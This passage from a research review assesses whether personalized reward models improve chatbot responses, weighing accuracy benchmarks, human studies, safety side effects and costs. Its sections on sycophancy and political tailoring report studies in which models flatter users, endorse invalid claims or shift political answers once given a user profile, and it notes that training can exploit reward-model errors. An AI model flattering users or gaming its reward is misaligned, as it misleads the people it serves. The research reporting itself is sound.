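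In word-by-word steering, the reward also has to outweigh the language model's own word probabilities. Suppose the language model gives "First" a 60% probability of beginning an answer about the wine stain, and "Blot" 30%. The difference in log π is 0.69. If λ is 1 and a personalized model correctly scores "Blot" 0.5 higher, the answer still begins with "First", because 0.5 is less than 0.69.

### Accuracy under word-by-word steering

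Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether accurate reward models are also good at steering. They introduced "policy accuracy", which is the share of held-out pairs for which the full steering score, log π + λr added up over all the words, is higher for the response the user chose. ("Policy" is the technical term for the language model that writes the responses.)

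On Reddit summaries, with 31 unseen users, LoRe had 83% accuracy as a reward model and 81% policy accuracy. A method that trains a small separate network for each user had 77% accuracy as a reward model, but its policy accuracy was only 50% to 55%, depending on the size of the language model. For the shared model, the figures were 74% and about 60%. The language model alone, with no reward, ranked 62% to 65% of pairs correctly, so most of the reward models made its ranking worse.

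The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between reward model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the two larger ones. If you knew which of two methods had the more accurate reward model, you could predict which had the higher policy accuracy 54% to 66% of the time. But these figures come from only eight methods. The tau between two unrelated rankings of eight items is typically about 0.3 away from zero, so the data can't distinguish no link from a moderate one. Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from response length. The steering score adds up log-probabilities, which are negative, so it penalizes long responses, while the score for the unsteered language model is an average per word and doesn't.

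On PRISM, tau was 0.17 to 0.29. The shared reward model was 64.5% accurate on the full test set, and the best personalized one was 62.7% accurate. Rezk and colleagues report a "complete ranking inversion" because VPL, which predicted preferences less accurately than the shared model, had the highest policy accuracy. However, VPL's policy accuracy was higher than the shared model's with only two of the four language models, and by at most two points. That test used one pair from each of 139 users, so its margin of error is about eight points.

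### Titles in the author's own words

Policy accuracy still measures only how a system ranks existing text. To evaluate newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and their titles. The language model writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the researcher's own, on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for 126 unseen users with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

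| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternative training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared model was 19 points more accurate than LoRe, yet their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.03 points of each other at all four sizes of language model. This suggests that neither reward model had much influence on the words the language model chose. If so, the result shows that accuracy doesn't help when the reward model has little influence, but it might still help when the influence is stronger. VPL and the alternative version of LoRe did change the titles, making them worse, though their results varied widely between runs. Across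 all methods, the correlation (tau) between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative.

The way Pref-LaMP's pairs were made may also weaken the link between prediction accuracy and response quality. The rejected title in each pair comes from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model can often pick the right title from its content, without any information about the author's taste. That would explain the shared model's 85% accuracy. It would also explain why higher accuracy improves responses so little, since a language model given the abstract already has the information it needs to write a title on the right subject.

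With language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not with the smallest one, putting eight of the user's past choices in the prompt worked better than any reward model. Some of that improvement may not come from personalization, because any researcher's titles would show the language model what academic titles look like, and the relevant examples also share vocabulary with the new abstract. Testing examples from a different author in the same field would show how much the user's own style contributes.

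Claims about steering often rely on scores from the same reward model that did the steering. Those scores aren't independent evidence, because the text was selected to score well on that model. In Pref-LaMP, the shared reward model scored the titles it had steered higher than unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although ROUGE-1 had barely changed.

### Pairs built from a user's criteria

Ma and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion with Personalized RewardBench, which pairs a response that meets a user's criteria with one that misses them. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user, and Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote both responses. Human annotators rated how well each response met the criteria on a scale of 1 to 5. Responses that met the criteria averaged 4.8 to 4.9, and those that missed them averaged 1.4 to 1.5.

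The researchers say the two responses differ only in personal fit, but annotators also rated the better-fitting one 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A model can therefore get some pairs right by picking the response that is better in general. Among models that didn't receive the user's criteria, the highest accuracy was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions with no information about the user. When it received the criteria, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so the pairs are easy for a model that knows what the user wants.

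Working that out from a user's history is much harder. In tests of five fine-tuned reward models on three subjects, adding a user profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter network but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subjects.

| Reward model | 3 billion | 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, no profile | 70.4% | 59.2% |
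| GPO with profile | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL with profile | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL with profile | 52.7% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe with profile | 67.1% | 59.9% |

With the larger network, VPL scores 7.4 points higher than the shared model. But that shared model scores 11 points lower than the smaller network's shared model, which beats every personalized model in the table. The paper's appendix also suggests that the shared model may have received some context about the user, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of personalization.

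Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts the quality of responses, using six reward models that were not personalized. They used each one to pick the best of 16 responses from a small language model, and also to train a copy of that language model. A larger language model then scored the responses from 0 to 1 against the users' criteria.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After training |
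| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

In both tests, the most accurate reward model produced the best responses and the least accurate came a close second. Training with two of the others made the language model worse. The researchers had turned off the usual penalty for moving far from the original language model, and without it, training can more easily exploit a reward model's mistakes.

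Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model, while Rezk and colleagues say that accuracy fails "catastrophically" as a way to choose a reward model. Their results are much more alike than these conclusions suggest. The rank correlations for Personalized RewardBench are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training, but these are Spearman coefficients, which are usually larger than Kendall's tau. Calculated from the table above, tau is 0.20 for best-of-16 and 0.33 for training, about the same as the 0.08 to 0.31 that Rezk and colleagues consider a failure.

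Personalized RewardBench predicted the results better than the earlier PersonalRewardBench, whose Spearman correlations were 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The judge also used the same criteria that shaped the test pairs, which favours the new benchmark. Because none of the six models was personalized, the experiment can't show whether better predictions about a person lead to better responses for them.

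### Choosing among 64 responses

Ma, Zhang and Zhao, three of the same researchers, later tested personalized reward models directly in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026). They had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt, which included information about the user. They then used ROUGE-L, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1, to measure how closely each response matched a reference text for that user.

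Picking the closest match every time gives the highest possible score, well above that of a single response. The best of four general reward models achieved at most 23% of that possible improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

The researchers tested six personalized methods on three datasets of explanations for product and business recommendations. Each method learned from up to eight of a user's past interactions and then chose among the 64 responses. The researchers compared these methods with their own small ranking network, which takes the language model's internal representation of the user profile as input and needs no labelled choices from the user.

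| Selector | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Small ranking network | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

SynthesizeMe did little better than picking at random, and the same kind of judge without a persona did about as well. The other methods improved the choice of response, but hardly any of the improvement came from personalization. When the researchers gave each user someone else's fitted weights or past examples, no trained method's score changed by more than 0.0008. Having the right user's data therefore accounts for at most about 1% of GPO's 0.073 lead over SynthesizeMe on Amazon.

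Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the prompt already contained the user's profile, so all 64 responses were adapted to the user before selection. The personalized methods had mainly learned to recognize a close match for anyone. This fits the Pref-LaMP result, where information in the prompt also helped more than a personalized reward. Ma, Zhang and Zhao measured only overlap with reference texts and leave a study with human readers to future work.

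### What people preferred

Two studies asked people to choose between personalized and unpersonalized responses.

| Method | People | Choices used to adapt | Rival | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF | 28 | 15 | GPT-4o's default response | 67% |
| FSPO | 50 | 9 | Original Llama 3.2 3B | 68.2% |
| FSPO | 50 | 9 | Llama 3.2 3B fine-tuned on sample responses | 72.3% |

The PReF volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested each person's profile on 15 further choices. The 95% interval for the win rate is 57.4% to 76.6%. Some people picked the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The appendix shows results for only 25 participants, with no explanation for the missing ones.

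GPT-4o's default response is a reasonable baseline, since OpenAI had trained the model on general human preferences. But it was a single response, while PReF selected from a large pool of rewrites in different styles. A shared reward model selecting from the same pool might also have beaten the default if, say, most of the volunteers liked a more confident tone. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a shared model only on simulated users, where PReF's win rate was about 10 points higher on PRISM and over 25 points higher in the seven-attribute test.

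FSPO is trained on synthetic users' choices and writes its responses without a separate reward model to select or steer them. Singh and colleagues had Prolific participants label nine pairs and then compare responses to 11 new questions. The researchers matched the responses for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so FSPO didn't win just by writing more.

In the test with real people, neither of the models compared with FSPO was a strong shared model. One was the original language model, and the other had learned to imitate responses from the synthetic dataset, but not which ones people in general prefer. Singh and colleagues did train a shared model on the same preferences as FSPO, but tested it only on simulated users, with GPT-4o as the judge. It beat the original model 72.4% of the time, while FSPO beat the original 82.6% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, FSPO would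 then beat the shared model about 64% of the time. If shared training accounted for the same proportion of FSPO's advantage with real people, FSPO would beat the shared model about 57% of the time with them.

Singh and colleagues also report 82.8% accuracy for FSPO on held-out PRISM choices, against 61.7% for a shared model. This 21-point gain is twice LoRe's unconfirmed gain. Their brief account doesn't give the number of test users or explain how they kept overlapping pairs apart. They didn't ask any PRISM participants to judge FSPO's responses.

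Each of these human studies measured first impressions in a single session. Kirk and colleagues' returning PRISM participants slightly preferred a personalized model to one trained on everyone's pooled choices. This comparison is closer to the one that matters here.

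## Is the gain large enough to replace a single default?

The gain is probably too small to justify replacing the default for most people. The best-controlled tests with real people found a gain of about one percentage point, which even small side effects would cancel. The case for replacing the default is stronger for people it serves badly, but a developer can help many of them while keeping the default for everyone else.

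### The case for customization

In the earlier example where a fifth of users belonged to a minority type, personalization gained 12.9 points for those users and lost 1.6 for everyone else. Suppose each user asks ten questions a day and the chatbot chooses between two responses each time. A minority user would get the response they prefer about 470 more times over a year, and a majority user about 58 fewer times. No study has shown a split like this among real users.

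Small gains also recur, because a new user supplies a few choices once and the model can use them for every later question. The gain might also be larger with long and varied user histories, which existing public datasets don't contain.

Some arguments for customization don't depend on accuracy. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) compares a default model to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build best. It also points out that a few developers and often fewer than 100 paid raters decide what a default model treats as a good answer. For instance, an early OpenAI system described a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. Customization could give users some control over what counts as a good answer, and better serve people who write in a dialect or have a disability. However, a system that infers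 users' tastes without telling them gives them much less control than one that asks.

### Do people rank chatbots differently?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports what looks like much stronger evidence against a single default. The researchers ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of the 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, using only that person's votes, and compared each ranking with the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. With Bradley-Terry rankings, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. The researchers call a single leaderboard "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

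Gârbacea and colleagues also ranked the chatbots with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a rating rises after a win and falls after a loss. The average correlation from the same votes was 0.43. They suggest that Elo smooths individual preferences towards the overall ranking. But each person's ratings started out equal and changed only with that person's votes, so the overall ranking could not have influenced them.

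Even the Elo figure isn't clear evidence of different tastes, because each person cast so few votes. The average user had 59 queries. If each query produced one vote between two of the 20 chatbots, that user judged each chatbot about six times. Suppose everybody had identical tastes, and the chatbots' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points (a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning). With six votes per chatbot, the standard error of each estimated strength would be about 150 points, more than the typical difference between chatbots. The user's ranking would then have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the true one, or about 0.39 if the user cast 25 votes in total. The reported average of 0.43 is therefore roughly what we'd expect from 115 people with identical tastes.

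The same problem affects the tests of individual users. Gârbacea and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation with the overall ranking for 42.6% of users when using Elo and 9.6% when using Bradley-Terry. With 20 chatbots, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant. Many users with ordinary tastes would therefore fail the test.

It's harder to explain why the Bradley-Terry figure is so much lower. A chatbot with two or three votes will often have won or lost all of them. The formula then has no finite best estimate of its strength, so the result depends on how the software handles such cases. Still, a chatbot that won every vote ought to rank near the top with either method. Such a large difference between two analyses of the same votes seems more likely to come from a problem with the fitting than from people's actual preferences. A useful check would be to rank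 the chatbots separately for each person using half of that person's votes, and see whether this predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

Real differences between people's rankings wouldn't necessarily require a personalized reward model either. A programmer and a poet may prefer different chatbots because they ask for different things, which a shared reward model can already take into account. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted people's Elo ratings from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than by assuming everyone was average. But they tested this on only 18 people, and chose the model's design by its results on the same 18.

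### What happened to safety and reasoning

Adapting a reward model to someone's tastes could damage its judgement in other areas. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax". They started with a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and trained a separate copy on each user's choices. They tested the copies on RewardBench, a general set of response pairs with known right answers. They report that safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

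The appendix also gives results for a shared model trained on everybody's choices.

| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | – | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Shared | 87% | 83% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Individual | 93% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Shared | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Individual | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Shared | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 82% | 77% |

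The large losses occurred only with simulated preferences. With real choices between Reddit summaries, the individual models lost nothing. The shared model lost more than the individual models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, where users' preferences conflict by design, the shared model's safety score fell by 22 points and its reasoning score by 26.

The damage seems to come from retraining a model on narrow or contradictory choices, whether or not the result is personalized. That is a reason to keep safety judgements separate from the part of the model that learns tastes, but not much of a reason to prefer a shared model. However, the Reddit choices were between summaries, so this test can't show what would happen with users who want unsafe or inaccurate answers.

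### Does personalization increase flattery?

Ryan and colleagues warn that a model that learns what someone likes may also learn to be sycophantic, telling them what they want to hear. Two recent experiments found that sycophancy often increases when a chatbot has information about the user.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They then asked five language models for advice on ten personal conflicts, taken from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly according to other Reddit users. A response counted as flattering if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong.

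When the models received a profile based on a student's conversations, flattery rose by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The full conversations had much smaller effects on the first three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the response, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information in the profile.

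*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular synthetic user. Agreement counted as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using another user's profile instead made little difference.

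These experiments put information about the user in the language model's prompt instead of using personalized reward models, so fitting a few weights may not have the same effect. But it could, because people's choices contain some preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one 28% of the time and less agreeable 20% of the time. The gap grew to 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In a five-country dataset focused on diverse values, the gap for such claims was slightly negative.

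A shared reward model averages over people who like agreement and people who don't. A personalized one could reward more flattery for people who like agreement, but it could also learn who wants to be told when they're wrong. These effects could offset each other, so the average effect could be small even if personalization made things worse for the people most easily misled by flattery.

### Does it narrow what people see?

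*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested chatbots with and without a memory of earlier conversations, and penalized flattery, unnecessary references to the user's life, and similar answers to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. For GPT-4o-mini, the variety score fell from 72 out of 100 to between 54 and 63, depending on the memory system. The score for leaving out irrelevant personal details fell from nearly 100 to between 38 and 78.

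The researchers wrote many of the questions to provoke these failures, so the drops would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Some loss of variety is intended, since a person who always wants a certain kind of answer should get similar ones. *MemBubble* (2026) also examines how memory reduces variety in open-ended tasks, but it uses fixed conversation histories, so it can't show whether answers continue to narrow as someone keeps using a chatbot.

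Political answers can shift as well. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT adjusted its answers to the account owner's inferred politics, through both custom instructions and memory. In Jain and colleagues' study, political explanations moved towards a student's views by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly.

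A single default can also make people more alike. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that when AI agents made choices for people, such as which Facebook page to follow, those choices became less distinctive and less diverse. Generic and personalized agents did not detectably differ on one measure, the psychological diversity of each person's choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) accepts that personalization can create filter bubbles, but argues that training on pooled preferences carries an opposite risk. It proposes limited personalization with explicit requirements for diversity.

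Which parts of an answer adapt to the user may matter more. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a language model tailored its news sources and rhetorical style to each participant, but its task was to provide accurate information. According to the paper's title, this kind of personalization can make people's beliefs more accurate.

### Options between one default and full customization

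The options differ in how much they ask of a new user and how much the developer has to store.

| Option | What a new user supplies | What the developer stores | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better shared model | Nothing | Nothing about the person | Gives the same scores to people who disagree |
| Written instructions | A sentence or two | That text | Misses tastes the user can't describe |
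| A few presets | One pick from a menu | The chosen setting | Fits some people poorly |
| Personal layer on a fixed core | Roughly 5 to 30 choices, or feedback from normal use | A few weights or a short profile | Adds about a point in current tests |
| Separate model for each person | Usually thousands of choices | A whole model | Impractical for newcomers |

Improving the shared model should come first, since it requires nothing more from users. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues gained far more by training a shared model on participants' choices than by personalizing it. Using a stronger model can also help. On Ryan and colleagues' disputed Chatbot Arena pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% with no information about the user, higher than any of the smaller Llama judges scored with a written profile. Adding a profile lowered Gemini's score to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues caution that Google may have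 trained Gemini on these public data.

Written instructions take little effort, and the user can see and change them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, more than half of o3's gain from knowing the user came from what participants had said about themselves. But demographic details don't always help. When Ryan and colleagues gave language models these details about PRISM participants, accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the smallest model and fell by half a point with the largest. If that holds more widely, developers have little reason to collect such details for this purpose. Instructions are also limited because people don't always know what they like or how to put it into words.

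Presets avoid some of that difficulty. Someone who picks between "brief" and "detailed" supplies up to one bit of information. In the earlier 65/35 example, each choice carried about 0.07 bits, so matching that would take at least 15 choices. This assumes the user picks the right preset, but they can switch if they don't like the results. Presets also suit the current evidence that two basis reward functions predict real choices about as well as a larger number does.

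A model with a personal layer on a fixed core first removes responses that fail shared standards, then ranks the rest by the person's weights. If someone asks about a wine stain, the first step removes a response that recommends mixing bleach and ammonia, even if its length suits the user. Kirk and colleagues propose a similar hierarchy for chatbots in general, in which no lower level can override a higher one. The law sets the outer limits, each developer adds its own rules, and users can adjust whatever remains, such as style and reading level.

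The core has to do more than block dangerous content. A flattering answer to a question about a family argument may break no safety rule, and there may be no agreed fact to check it against. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. The system would have to recognize such questions, and it will sometimes get that wrong.

### A break-even example

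Suppose a chatbot writes two responses to each question and shows the one with the higher score. A shared model picks the response the user prefers 64 times in 100, and a personalized model does so 65 times. If the two models disagree on ten of those 100 questions, switching to the personalized model changes ten responses for a net gain of one. On average, 5.5 of the changes are improvements and 4.5 are new mistakes.

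A user who asks ten questions a day would get a net gain of about 37 preferred responses a year. One user would hardly notice this, but for a company with a million such users, the total is about 37 million a year.

If personalization also causes errors, and each error is ten times as bad as showing the less preferred response, one extra error per 1,000 questions cancels the gain. We can use Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results to estimate how easily this might happen if we assume that a personalized reward model increases inappropriate agreement as much as a profile in the prompt does. The table gives the share of questions that would have to pose a risk of inappropriate agreement for the gain to disappear.

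| Increase in wrongful agreement on such questions | If it's as bad as a missed preference | If it's ten times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points (least affected model) | Never cancels the gain | 33% of questions |
| 7.0 points (average) | 14% | 1.4% |
| 21.4 points (most affected model) | 4.7% | 0.5% |

The comparisons also take the user's time, five minutes for ten at 30 seconds each. To make up for that within a year, each of the 37 extra preferred responses would have to be worth about eight seconds to the user. Someone who asks one question a week gains a net of about one preferred response every two years, so each would have to be worth nearly ten minutes to make up for the time at the same rate. Kirk and colleagues add that people from minority groups may need the most adjustment, and so have to do the most work. Learning preferences from ordinary use avoids this work, but they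 warn that it makes unwanted profiling more likely.

The same calculation applies to privacy, although the figures are guesses. If each extra preferred response is worth one cent, the yearly benefit is 37 cents. The risk of a leak of the user's stored data would cancel that benefit if a leak had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the user $365. A leak should do less harm if the developer stores only the two fitted weights and deletes the hundreds of conversations used to fit them.

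### Disagreements about numbers and about values

Experiments could settle some of these disputes. A study of people who agree to share months of conversations could show whether the gain grows beyond one point. To measure personalization's effect on flattery directly, researchers could run Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages through the same chatbot, once with a shared reward model and once with personalized ones.

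Better data won't settle how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. In the example at the start, personalization helps a fifth of users a lot and makes things slightly worse for the rest. Someone who cares most about the worst-off would accept that, while someone who thinks a product shouldn't get worse for most of its users might not. Letting people opt in would reduce the conflict, but only if those who would benefit know it.

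People also disagree about what a chatbot should aim for. Pairwise accuracy measures how well a model predicts what someone will choose, and Kirk and colleagues point out that this may differ from what the person would endorse on reflection. A user may pick the flattering response every time and still wish the chatbot were more honest. The break-even point depends heavily on how much worse a flattering answer is than a missed preference, which is partly a judgement about what a chatbot should aim for.

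People also dispute the limits of the fixed core. Kirk and colleagues accept that one developer might let users build a chatbot with far-left or far-right views while another permits only centrist ones. An experiment could measure how much each policy changes users' opinions, but people would still disagree about how much common ground a society needs and who should decide.
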